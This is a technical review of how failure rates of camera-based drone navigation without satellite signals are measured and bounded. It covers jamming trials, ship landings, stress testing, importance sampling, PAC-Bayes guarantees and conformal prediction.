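The organisers publish a catalogue of the tests and a log of what they transmitted and when, so outsiders can work out which signals a receiver was exposed to. In *Jammertest* (2026), they say that they do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their own findings. They also want survival at the event to become a selling point. A company whose drone failed therefore has little reason to report it.

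*GNSS-Denied Architecture for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Train García, de Frutos Carro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight by the Spanish company UAV Navigation, using a 10-kilogram electric aircraft that takes off vertically and cruises at 15 to 30 metres per second. The organisers jammed the signals for five minutes with a 2-watt transmitter, then sent counterfeit signals for a fixed position while they continued to jam other frequencies. The autopilot raised a spoofing alarm and stopped using the satellite data. The company reports that the aircraft stayed on its planned route for the rest of the flight.

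To do this, the aircraft combined visual odometry, which drifts by about 1% of the distance flown, with images it had stored while flying over the same ground with working satellite navigation. At its normal speed it covers 4.5 to 9 kilometres in five minutes, so odometry alone would have drifted by roughly 45 to 90 metres. The stored images can correct this drift, but only on a route the aircraft has flown before and at between half and twice the original height, so the method suits regular patrols better than flights over unfamiliar ground.

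The attack was also much easier to recognise than one that shifts the false position slowly. The counterfeit signals indicated a stationary aircraft, but the real one was flying at 15 metres per second and had moved 150 metres after ten seconds.

Train García and colleagues do not report the position error for this flight, how long the aircraft flew without satellite navigation, or how many attempts it made. The errors in their paper come from other flights, which they recorded and processed afterwards. On a 36-kilometre route, a neural network that matched camera images to satellite images had an average error of 31 metres. Odometry that drifts by 1% of the distance flown would be about 360 metres off by the end of that route. On a 187-kilometre route, matching the shape of the terrain gave an average error of 239 metres.

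They conclude from these results that drift stays below 0.1% of the distance travelled, but 239 metres is 0.13% of 187 kilometres. A percentage is also misleading for a system with map fixes, because a longer route lowers it without making any position more accurate. If the 36-kilometre flight had been half as long with the same 31-metre error, the percentage would have been 0.17%.

In a press release published by Drones as *UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía's Flight Control Solution Reaffirms Its Resilient Navigation Against Jamming*, the company claims that the drone coped "in every case" with a wide range of jamming and spoofing, but its paper describes only one of these cases.

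### The US Navy's trials at sea

In October 2026, the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division announced that a drone using its software had flown missions and landed on ships at sea without GPS or a pilot (*Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships*, Seapower, 2026). The drone's camera recognises the shape of the ship, and the software predicts how the deck will rise and fall so that the drone touches down gently.

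Landing on a ship, like tracking a person, requires only a relative position, and the ship has the visual features that open water lacks. The drone still has to get close enough to see the ship, and the statement does not include how accurately it navigated until then. It also omits the number of landings, the wave height and any failed attempts. The trials show that such a landing is possible, and the navy plans operational testing next.

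Navigating for hours over open sea is harder. The Naval Postgraduate School and the company Rhoman Aerospace tested a visual-inertial system on a ScanEagle, a small fixed-wing drone, near San Clemente Island off California. *Long-Standing Navy Program Accelerates Drone, AI, and Technology Development Under Field Conditions* (Adames, 2025), an official photo caption, describes Rhoman's engineers installing their system at one of the school's field events in May 2025 but gives no flight results. *Oślepili drona nad otwartym oceanem. Sześć godzin później wynik zaskoczył* (Łysoń, 2026) reports the company's claims that the drone flew for six hours a few kilometres from land and that its drift without GPS was less than 0.5% of the distance flown.

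No figure is given for how much of the six hours the drone flew without GPS. At 100 kilometres per hour, 0.5% drift produces an error of up to 250 metres after half an hour and up to 3 kilometres after six hours. If the drone switched GPS back on between tests, it never had to navigate with the larger error. Łysoń also notes the lack of detailed results for night, heavy rain or rough seas.

A drift of 0.5% would be remarkable if the camera saw only moving water, because at 100 kilometres per hour, a steady current of 0.14 metres per second, much slower than walking pace, would cause that much drift on its own. Rhoman says it has adapted its algorithms to moving waves, and the system can also use maps. The island may also have helped if it was in view.

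### A demonstration at 16,000 metres

High altitude makes map matching easier in some ways. The companies UAVOS and Mira Aerospace tested the NAVAI system at 16,000 metres on the ApusNeo18, a solar-type endurance aircraft. Mitchell (2026), in *Uavos And Mira Aerospace Validate Navai For Reliable Uas Positioning*, reports that NAVAI compares camera images with a stored map and can find the aircraft's position from a single image if the ground has enough visible features.

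That is plausible because the camera that covers 36 by 27 metres from a height of 25 metres would cover about 23 by 17 kilometres from 16,000 metres, and few areas of that size look alike. Cloud is a bigger problem at that height, since it can hide the whole view. The companies published no position error, and Mitchell calls the evidence narrow because it rests on one test.

### Reports from the war in Ukraine

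Ukrainian officials say that Russia now uses optical navigation on some of its long-range drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia equips Geran drones with optical navigation resistant to GPS jamming* (2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, and Ukrainian military intelligence. Both describe systems that compare camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare does not affect a drone flying this way. That is true of jamming, but cloud, darkness or snow could still make the image matching fail.

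Neither source gives a position error or the number of flights or losses. Wreckage can show what equipment a drone carried, but seldom whether it was working. Whether a drone reaches its target also proves little about the camera. It may go off course because of a false position fix, a mechanical fault or damage from air defences, and it may arrive with the help of satellite and inertial navigation, which military intelligence says work alongside the camera system.

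Even a reliable count of stray drones would not give a failure rate without the total number that flew with the system. Ten stray drones would be a 50% failure rate if 20 flew and 1% if 1,000 flew. Russia has no reason to publish that total, and Ukraine has reasons to keep its own estimates secret.

### How far each kind of report can be trusted

The main differences lie in who controlled the test and what they published.

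| Flights | Who set the conditions | Published position error | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRIN-D, 2024 | Organisers | 6–11 m, measured by the winner | Described by the winner |
| UAV Navigation at Jammertest | Organisers chose the signals | None for the flight | None |
| Navy ship landings | Navy | None | None |
| ScanEagle over the sea | Navy school and company | Below 0.5% of distance, from the company | None |
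| NAVAI | Companies | None | None |
| Russian drones | No controlled test | None | None |

An advantage of a competition is that a team cannot withdraw a bad flight after the final. The results therefore show that six of nine funded teams could not fly 100 metres, which a collection of successful demonstrations would not have revealed. That share of teams does not measure the failure rate of any one system, and the winner's six flights at Erding are too few to establish a low failure rate.

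At Jammertest, the organisers control the attack, but participants choose the route and the stored images and decide whether to publish. A company running its own demonstration usually controls all four. It could make the result much more informative by announcing the number of flights in advance and publishing every flight, including aborted ones.

According to Maanmittauslaitos, Finland's national land survey, the EU-funded ORDEAL project includes four drone test campaigns with jamming and harsh seasonal conditions. The evaluation covers position accuracy and the time each team takes to complete the course.

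## Measuring a failure rate by trials and simulation

When the building-outline system over Denver searched within 12 kilometres, its final position was more than 100 metres off on two of seven flights. Terlizzi and Fathian's flights covered 14.57 kilometres in total, and the system kept 887 images. The two failures were 29% of flights, one failure every 7.3 kilometres, or 0.2% of images. The rate per image means little, because the researchers scored each flight once, at its end, and did not score each image.

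The measured failure rate depends on the failure criterion as much as on the denominator. With a search radius of 6 kilometres, all seven flights ended within 100 metres of the true position, so the observed failure rate was zero at that limit. Three of the seven flights would count as failures at a limit of 25 metres, and five at 10 metres. The criterion also has to specify which of the four kinds of failure it covers.

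A rate also needs stated conditions. The Denver flights all took place near midday, so they give no failure rate for dusk.

### Converting between flights, hours and images

Suppose a drone has one false fix per 1,000 flights, and each flight lasts 20 minutes at 10 metres per second. That is 3 false fixes per 1,000 hours, or one per 12,000 kilometres. Using the rate per hour or per kilometre to predict false fixes on longer flights assumes that the risk is constant along the route. If most false fixes happen just before landing, flights twice as long will have about the same rate per flight and half the rate per hour.

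Going from images to flights takes a stronger assumption. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the case of a taxiing aircraft whose camera must recognise no-entry signs. A network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety target allows fewer than 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the system misses the sign with probability

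$$P(\text{missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

With $p=0.1$, this is about 5 in 100,000, comfortably within the target. The target would still hold with $p$ just below 0.124.

But successive images of one sign look alike. Suppose glare hides the sign completely on 1% of approaches, and the network misses 9.1% of images on the other approaches. The average miss rate per image is still 10%, yet the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the target.

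Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated. He argues that engineers may assume independence when they set the requirement, but must verify the finished system on realistic sequences, without that assumption. In the glare example, the network meets its per-image requirement but the system still misses its target, so testing on sequences is essential.

### How much a run of successes proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

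$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is accurate for large $n$ but too high for small $n$.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

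Seven successes in seven flights are compatible with a system that fails on one flight in three. If the true failure rate were above 35%, seven successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that 10 successes in 10 landings and 200 in 200 both give a success rate of 100%. They propose calculating the probability that the controller's true reliability meets a required level, and using that probability to decide whether to approve the controller, reject it or continue testing. Suppose the requirement is 95% reliability and, before testing, every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The probability that the controller meets the requirement is then 43% after 10 successes in 10 landings and above 99.99% after 200 in 200.

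The rule of three also applies to hourly failure rates if the risk is constant over time. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. One drone would have to fly non-stop for 34 years, or 100 drones for ten hours a day over 300 days. A single failure would raise the total needed to about 474,000 hours. If the developer retrains the network halfway through, it is unclear how many of the earlier hours still count.

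Failure rates estimated from small samples are just as uncertain when the samples include failures. Two failures in seven Denver flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 66%, taking each end of the range as a one-sided 95% limit. Terlizzi and Fathian also pool their results for three search radii and report 19 successes in 21 trials. If those trials were independent, the upper limit would be 27%. But they are the same seven flights counted three times, so they don't justify lowering the upper limit to 27%.

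Developers can also bias a success rate by using the same trials to choose a system and to measure it. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, repeatedly retrain a network that detects helipads. They count each version's successful landings in a fixed number of simulated attempts and use the counts to choose the next training settings. This is a sensible way to improve the network, but the best version's measured success rate is probably higher than its true rate. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 90% and each makes 20 attempts, there is a 73% chance that at least one version lands every time. To get an unbiased estimate, developers need to run new trials after choosing a version.

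### Correlated images

A drone can record thousands of images in a flight, but if the sun is low or the ground is covered in snow, many of them may fail together. Let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two images from the same flight. It is 0 if one failure says nothing about the next image, and 1 if all the images in a flight succeed or fail together. With $n$ images in total and $m$ per flight, the equivalent number of independent images is roughly

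$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Ten flights of 1,000 images each, with a correlation of 0.1 between images from the same flight, are equivalent to about 99 independent images (10,000/100.9). If none of the 10,000 images fails, the rule of three suggests an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.03% it would give for 10,000 independent images.

Taking more images on the same ten flights hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 100 at this correlation. Spreading the 10,000 images over 100 flights raises it to about 917. This estimate may be too high if all the flights follow one route on one day, since the flights are then correlated too.

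Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images are needed to estimate the sign detector's miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger error. If there are 12 images of each sign, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement rises to about 55,000 images from 4,600 approaches. Pai calls his figure pessimistic because his formula holds for any distribution of the data. A less general method could need fewer images, but they would still have to come from approaches that differ from each other.

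### Weighting conditions by exposure

A system's overall failure rate depends on how often it meets each condition. If a share $w_c$ of flights takes place in condition $c$, and the failure rate there is $p_c$, the total is

$$P=\sum_c w_c\,p_c.$$

The shares should describe flights with jammed satellite navigation, because the drone depends on its camera only during jamming. The following figures are invented.

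| Condition | Share of jammed flights | Failure rate per flight | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns without snow | 70% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Farmland without snow | 25% | 0.04% | 0.010% |
| Forest under fresh snow | 5% | 2% | 0.100% |
| All flights | 100% | – | 0.117% |

Snowy forest accounts for 5% of flights but 85% of failures. A developer who tested only over towns would report a failure rate of 0.01%, about a twelfth of the true overall rate. If the operator cancelled flights over snowy forest, the overall rate would fall to 0.018%.

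The rare condition also contributes most of the uncertainty. If the developer makes 30 flights over snowy forest and none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate there is still 9.5%, which could by itself add 0.48 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Thousands more flights over towns would not reduce this figure, so the next test flights should be over snowy forest.

Jiang and Yang stress that a reliability figure of this kind is an average over stated conditions, not a worst case. An operator in Lapland can't use the total in the table, but can recalculate it with the local share of each condition if the developer publishes the rate for each one.

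### Importance sampling

Simulation makes more trials practical, but drawing conditions at random and counting failures is slow when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability $P$ with a typical error of 10%, this method needs about $100/P$ runs, or 10 million runs for a probability of 1 in 100,000. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that failures as rare as one in a billion may take billions of runs.

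Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f(x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the condition in run $i$, $p$ is its probability in real use, and $q$ is its probability in the simulation. The value $f$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the sun shines straight into the camera on one flight in 1,000, and the drone fails on half of those flights and no others. The true failure rate is 0.05%, so 1,000 ordinary simulated flights have a 61% chance of producing no failures. If the sun is instead in the camera on half of the 1,000 simulated flights, about 250 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.05%.

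The method needs a $q$ above zero wherever a failure can happen in real use. A simulation that never includes snow will miss every failure caused by snow, however many runs it includes. Failures in conditions that the engineers thought safe can also change the estimate a lot. A run without glare has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so one unexpected failure in such a run would add 0.2 percentage points, which is four times the original estimate.

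Importance sampling tightens the upper bound on the failure probability only slightly when failures are fairly common. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a simulated quadcopter that has to stay between two heights. Its failure probability was about 1.37%, estimated from 100 million runs. With one million samples, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, and the ordinary binomial method gave 1.43%.

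### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrates it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. At each step of a simulation, the search algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a change to the camera image. It receives a penalty for each unlikely disturbance and a much larger one if the simulation ends without a failure. Over repeated simulations, it learns to find the most likely sequences of disturbances that cause a failure.

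In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a simulated Cessna that steered along a taxiway by camera. A small network received one image per second, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and was never much more than 1 metre from it after 20 seconds.

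When each pixel could change by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search found a sequence of 21 altered images that drove the aircraft more than 10 metres from the centreline. The changes first steered the aircraft to the right and then sharply to the left. They darkened the taxiway's edge lines and worked best when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. Unlike a failure rate alone, this result gives the developers a specific weakness to fix.

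Random simulation and importance sampling estimate a failure probability, while adaptive stress testing only finds failures. Julian and colleagues, who used adaptive stress testing, assumed that small image changes are more likely than large ones, but did not measure how often such changes occur on real taxiways. A search that finds a failure every time it runs may be finding the same one-in-a-billion event each time. Delecki and colleagues also warn that such searches tend to settle on one failure and miss others.

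The searches are still useful when failures are too rare to appear in random tests. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and another search method to commercial self-driving software, which fails far less often than standard driver models. The researchers extracted recurring patterns from the failures they found, and these patterns caused collisions again in both the same traffic scenes and similar ones.

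### A runway detector in a flight simulator

Some methods both find failures and estimate their probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) applies such a method to a network that detects runways in images from a landing aircraft's camera. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. A flight simulator generated the images for approach angles of 1 to 7 degrees and distances of 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

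Moss and colleagues assumed that real approach angles cluster around 3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the need for a detection grows as the aircraft gets closer. After each round of tests, they fitted a statistical model to predict where the network would fail. They chose the next images from areas where the model's predictions were uncertain, where they changed from success to failure, and where they indicated that failure was likely.

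The researchers were looking for difficult images, so the 57% of images in which the network missed the runway (571 of 999) overstates its failure rate. Weighting the images by how often each angle and distance should occur gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images. The estimate settled after just over 400 images.

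The estimate relies on the fitted model, which predicts the outcome for combinations that nobody simulated. The method's error was below 1% of the true probability on three artificial problems with known answers, but the runway detector had no known answer to compare with.

The 0.58% is also a rate per image. If each approach had 100 images and failures were independent, the network would miss the runway at least once on 44% of approaches. If the network failed on either all the images in an approach or none, it would miss the runway on only 0.58% of approaches, but in every image of those approaches. The actual rate per approach is probably between these figures, because the failures in this test formed connected regions of angle and distance.

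The calculation varied only angle and distance. Moss and colleagues suggest adding weather, time of day, roll angle and other airports, and emphasise that the result depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions. The 0.58% figure is therefore good evidence that the method needs fewer simulations, but weak evidence of how often the detector would fail in real service.

### Checking a simulator against real flights

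More runs reduce the random error of a simulation, but they don't correct a simulator that renders snow inaccurately. In one example, *ScenicProver* (2025) calculates a lower bound on the chance that a drone stays inside a corridor, and this bound depends on the number of simulations. The example assumes, among other things, a satellite position error of at most 1.5 metres under poor reception and visual-inertial odometry rated for horizontal winds up to 6 metres per second. More simulations can't show that these assumptions hold under jamming or in a storm. Similarly, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) says that a safety guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the model of its camera images is accurate.

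One way to check a simulator is to repeat real flights in it. *Crazyflow* (2026) did this with a small drone, using five real flights along each of four paths and simulating each flight from the same starting state. On all four paths, its simulated positions were closer to the real ones than those of competing simulators. This is good evidence about how the drone moves, but not about how often its camera system would fail.

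Comparing success rates is more direct but takes many flights. *FlightDiffusion* (2025) tested nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality, and concluded that overall performance was statistically equivalent. With so few flights per manoeuvre, a large difference can go unnoticed. A drone that fails 10% of the time completes 20 flights in a row 12% of the time, so 20 flights may not distinguish it from one that almost never fails.

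Field tests can also show whether simulated failures are real. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six drone faults found in simulation also occurred in field tests. The other two came from differences in how the simulator handled geofences and emergency responses. Such tests can expose false alarms, but they won't reveal failures that happen only in reality, because they check only failures already found in simulation.

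When simulation and reality disagree, replacing one simulated part at a time with the real one can locate the cause. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) used six levels of realism to test a drone that searches fields for weeds. The tests started with a full simulation and then added the real positions of the weeds. At the fifth level, the drone had prior information from a real flight, but its observations still came from a detailed aerial image of the field. The sixth level added live camera images and the real flight controller. For map matching, a developer could similarly run real winter images through the software before adding real odometry and then real flight.

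Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe approaches from their simulations and comparing the network's output on the real and simulated images. This would test the simulator at little expense but leave the dangerous approaches unchecked. A test pilot could cover some of those by flying the aircraft while the network's output is recorded but not used for control.

### Failure rates under attack

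The weighted average no longer gives the drone's failure rate when an attacker chooses the conditions. In the invented example, the drone fails on 0.117% of jammed flights overall, but on 2% of those over snowy forest. An attacker can therefore raise the failure rate to 2% without tampering with the camera or the network, by jamming the drone only on days when it flies over snowy forest.

Deliberate changes to an image can cause much larger errors than random ones. Julian and colleagues ran their taxiing test with both calculated and random image changes, each limited to 0.035 per pixel. For the random changes, they tried 5,000 patterns on every image and kept the one that affected the network most. The aircraft still stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, whereas calculated changes drove it more than 10 metres away. A failure rate measured with random noise would therefore be almost useless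 for predicting failures caused by an attacker who can calculate the changes.

The useful figure is the failure probability under the most damaging attack $a$ in a stated set $A$ of possible attacks:

$$P_{\text{worst}}=\max_{a\in A}P(\text{failure}\mid a).$$

The set $A$ is the threat model. It has to specify what the attacker can change and by how much, what they know about the system, and how often they can try. In the taxiing test, the search found no failure with pixel changes of 0.027 but found one with 0.028, so whether the system can be called "robust to image changes" depends on the limit. Even at 0.027, a better search might find a failure.

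The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. An attacker who can also see which attempts worked can raise the success rate by repeating them.

The attack success rate under a stated threat model should be reported alongside the failure rate for ordinary flights, not averaged into it. An average would depend on the share of flights under attack, which is not stable. Attackers have good reason to use only methods that work, so last year's count of attacks may be far too low once someone discovers a weakness.

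The threat model must also include the drone's own error checks. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) concerns changes to sensor data that pass these checks as statistically normal but seriously disrupt the mission. If a test uses only attacks that the checks were designed to catch, it will underestimate the success rate of an attacker who knows how the checks work.

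## Statistical guarantees for surroundings not seen in training

A drone that learned to avoid trees in 4,000 simulated forests will have to fly in forests it has never encountered. If its developers test the finished drone in fresh forests, a binomial bound gives an upper limit on its failure rate. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds let them use the same forests to train the drone and to calculate a guarantee. The guarantee covers the average failure rate in new forests if they come from the same distribution as the training forests.

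### The PAC-Bayes bound

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, adapted such a bound from learning theory to robots. Developers draw $N$ environments at random, where an environment is everything outside the robot that affects its flight, such as the position of every tree. In each one they measure a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe flight. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

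$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\le C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in the $N$ sampled environments, and $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in new ones. $P$ is a probability distribution over policies, and the drone draws one policy from it before flying. The developers chose the prior distribution $P_0$ without using the $N$ environments, and the KL divergence measures how far training moved $P$ from $P_0$. $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the sampled environments are so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

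With $N=4{,}000$, $\delta=0.01$ and a KL of 0, the logarithm is 9.45. Dividing by 8,000 and taking the square root gives 0.034, so the bound adds 3.4 percentage points to the measured failure rate. If the drone crashed in 5% of the sampled forests, it would crash in at most 8.4% of new ones on average.

A KL divergence of 0 means that the developers did not change the policies after seeing the 4,000 forests. If training changes the policies so much that the KL divergence reaches 100, the added term grows to 11.7 percentage points. Developers therefore often train a good prior on one set of environments, then adjust it slightly on a second set and calculate the bound from the second set.

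The square-root formula is loose when failures are rare, because it can't give a limit below 3.4% in this example. If $R$ is the fraction under the root, a tighter version is

$$C_{\text{new}}\le\bigl(\sqrt{C_{\text{train}}+R}+\sqrt{R}\bigr)^2.$$

With no crashes in 4,000 forests, this gives 0.47%.

### Guarantees for obstacle courses and wind

In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) applied the method to a simulated drone. The drone flew for up to 12 seconds through a tunnel of randomly placed cylinders, while a network used a depth image to choose among 25 short manoeuvres. With 4,000 training courses and the tighter formula, the bound on the average cost was 21.55% at 99% confidence. Veer and Majumdar present this as a guarantee that the drone will get through 78.45% of unseen courses on average.

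That reading is too generous because the cost is the share of the 12 seconds that remains when the drone hits something, rather than a pass or fail. A drone that crashed after 9.6 seconds on every course would have a cost of 20% and meet the guarantee without completing any course. In 5,000 new simulated courses, the average cost was 18.43%. Since the cost of a crash cannot exceed 100%, at least 18.43% of those flights must have ended in a crash.

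Increasing the number of training courses from 1,000 to 4,000 tightened the guarantee, lowering the bound from 26.02% to 21.55%, but the drone performed no better in new courses, where its cost stayed at about 18.4%.

Majumdar and colleagues also flew a real 75-gram drone, steered by a mix of 100 simple rules weighted by their results in 1,000 simulated environments. The guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 five-second flights at 2 metres per second. This is encouraging but compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The drone had no obstacle sensor; a motion-capture system located the obstacles and supplied simulated depth readings, so the test did not include the errors of a real camera.

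These guarantees may not hold if the wind differs from the wind in training. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) calculated a "funnel" for each of seven manoeuvres, a region that the drone cannot leave as long as the wind stays within a set limit. During training, they counted a manoeuvre as a collision if an obstacle touched any part of its funnel, even if the drone would have missed the obstacle.

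This bounded the average cost at 19.7% for any wind within the limit, which guarantees completing 80.3% of the course on average. In simulation, the cost was 15.7% without wind and 19.0% with it. In a similar test with a simulated car, a planner trained without funnels had a bound of 16.66% but a cost of 17.38% under disturbances, so its guarantee did not hold.

The permitted wind was weak and could accelerate the drone by at most 0.1 m/s². By comparison, air resistance slowed the fast forest drone of Zhang, Hu and colleagues by more than 5 m/s². Wind can also change the drone's view, which can lead the network to choose a different manoeuvre. Gurgen and colleagues argue that the funnels keep this effect small, and their simulated results support this, but the funnels alone do not prove it.

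### Predicting a crash in time to stop

A policy that fails on a fifth of its flights may still be useful if the drone can detect an imminent failure. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to predict crashes. This network receives 20 depth images per second and bases each prediction on the latest four. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Stopping takes about half a second, so the warning has to come at least ten images before the collision.

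The researchers used 10,000 simulated environments to train a prior and another 10,000 to calculate the bound. They then made 15 real flights in each of two settings, again with artificial depth images from a motion-capture system. Whenever the predictor stopped the drone, they repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed.

| Measure | Random obstacles | Extra obstacles hidden behind others |
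|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the policy alone, simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions, simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions, real flights | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Missed crashes, real flights | 0 of 2 | 0 of 9 |

All three wrong predictions in real flights were false alarms. But with only 11 crashes to predict, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24%.

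A bound on the overall error rate also does not show how many crashes a predictor misses. If a drone crashes on one flight in eight, a predictor that never raises an alarm is right 87.5% of the time. Farid, Snyder and colleagues therefore derived separate bounds for missed crashes and false alarms. They also added a weight to training that lets developers accept more of one error to reduce the other. The bounds depend mainly on how many examples of the rarer outcome the training data contain.

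### Detecting a change that affects the task

A failure predictor's guarantee no longer holds once the surroundings change, so the drone also needs a way to detect the change. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that checks whether the drone performs worse than its PAC-Bayes bound. Many other detectors look for unusual images or uncertain network outputs, but an unusual image may be harmless.

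Let $\bar c$ be the average cost over $n$ new flights and $C_{\max}$ the upper bound from training. The detector reports a harmful change if

$$\bar c-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}}>C_{\max}.$$

The square root allows for bad luck in the new flights. With $\delta'=0.04$ and a 1% risk that $C_{\max}$ is wrong, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The average cost has to exceed the bound by 40 percentage points after ten flights before the detector raises an alarm, but only by 13 points after 100 flights.

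A mirrored test can show that the new surroundings are no harder than the old ones, and developers can limit its error rate too. If neither test gives a clear result, the detector returns "unknown". Because an "unknown" does not count as a miss, a detector with a low guaranteed miss rate can still fail to flag most harmful changes.

The researchers made ten real flights in each setting and scored them with a penalty that increased as the drone came closer than 30 centimetres to an obstacle. The detector correctly raised no alarm when there were fewer obstacles. It raised one when a fan produced wind of about 5 metres per second, which depth images cannot show. When the gaps between obstacles were narrower, it raised no alarm because its confidence reached only 0.81, below the required 0.95.

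In a simulated setting that looked different but was no harder for the drone, two detectors based on the network's output scores flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets. The task-driven detector flagged 0.1%.

The detector's main drawback is that it can react only after the drone has flown badly. Farid, Veer and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using predictions of how badly the drone will fly. The method is also harder to apply to map matching, because a drone under jamming cannot measure its position error the way it can measure its distance to obstacles. It could perhaps run the check before the jamming starts, by comparing map matches with good satellite positions.

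### Conformal prediction

PAC-Bayes bounds limit an average over many flights. Conformal prediction instead gives each estimate a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. It works with any trained network and needs only a set of calibration images with known true values.

Suppose a developer has 19 calibration images and wants to draw circles that contain the true position 90% of the time. The map matcher estimates a position for each image, and the developer sorts the 19 errors by size. If the 18th smallest is 14 metres, the system draws a circle of radius 14 metres around every new estimate. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest.

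In general, for a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration images, the radius is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration images, and 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of images, so the method can't give a finite radius.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 images, the developer has an 8% chance of drawing a set whose circles contain the true position less than 80% of the time. Farid, Snyder and colleagues call this the main difference from PAC-Bayes, where developers can make the risk of an unlucky training set as small as they like by lowering $\delta$. But conformal prediction needs less data.

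The same idea works for a complete pose. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, use a network that finds 11 known points on a satellite. For point $k$, it outputs the most likely pixel $q_k$ and a probability $p_k$. If $y_k$ is the true pixel, the score of a calibration image is

$$s=\max_k\; p_k\,\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert,$$

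so a large error counts for more if the network was confident. Ranking these scores gives a threshold $\tau$, and each point in a new image gets a disc of radius $\tau/p_k$. With $\tau=1.2$ pixels, a point with a probability of 0.6 gets a 2-pixel disc, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets a 12-pixel disc.

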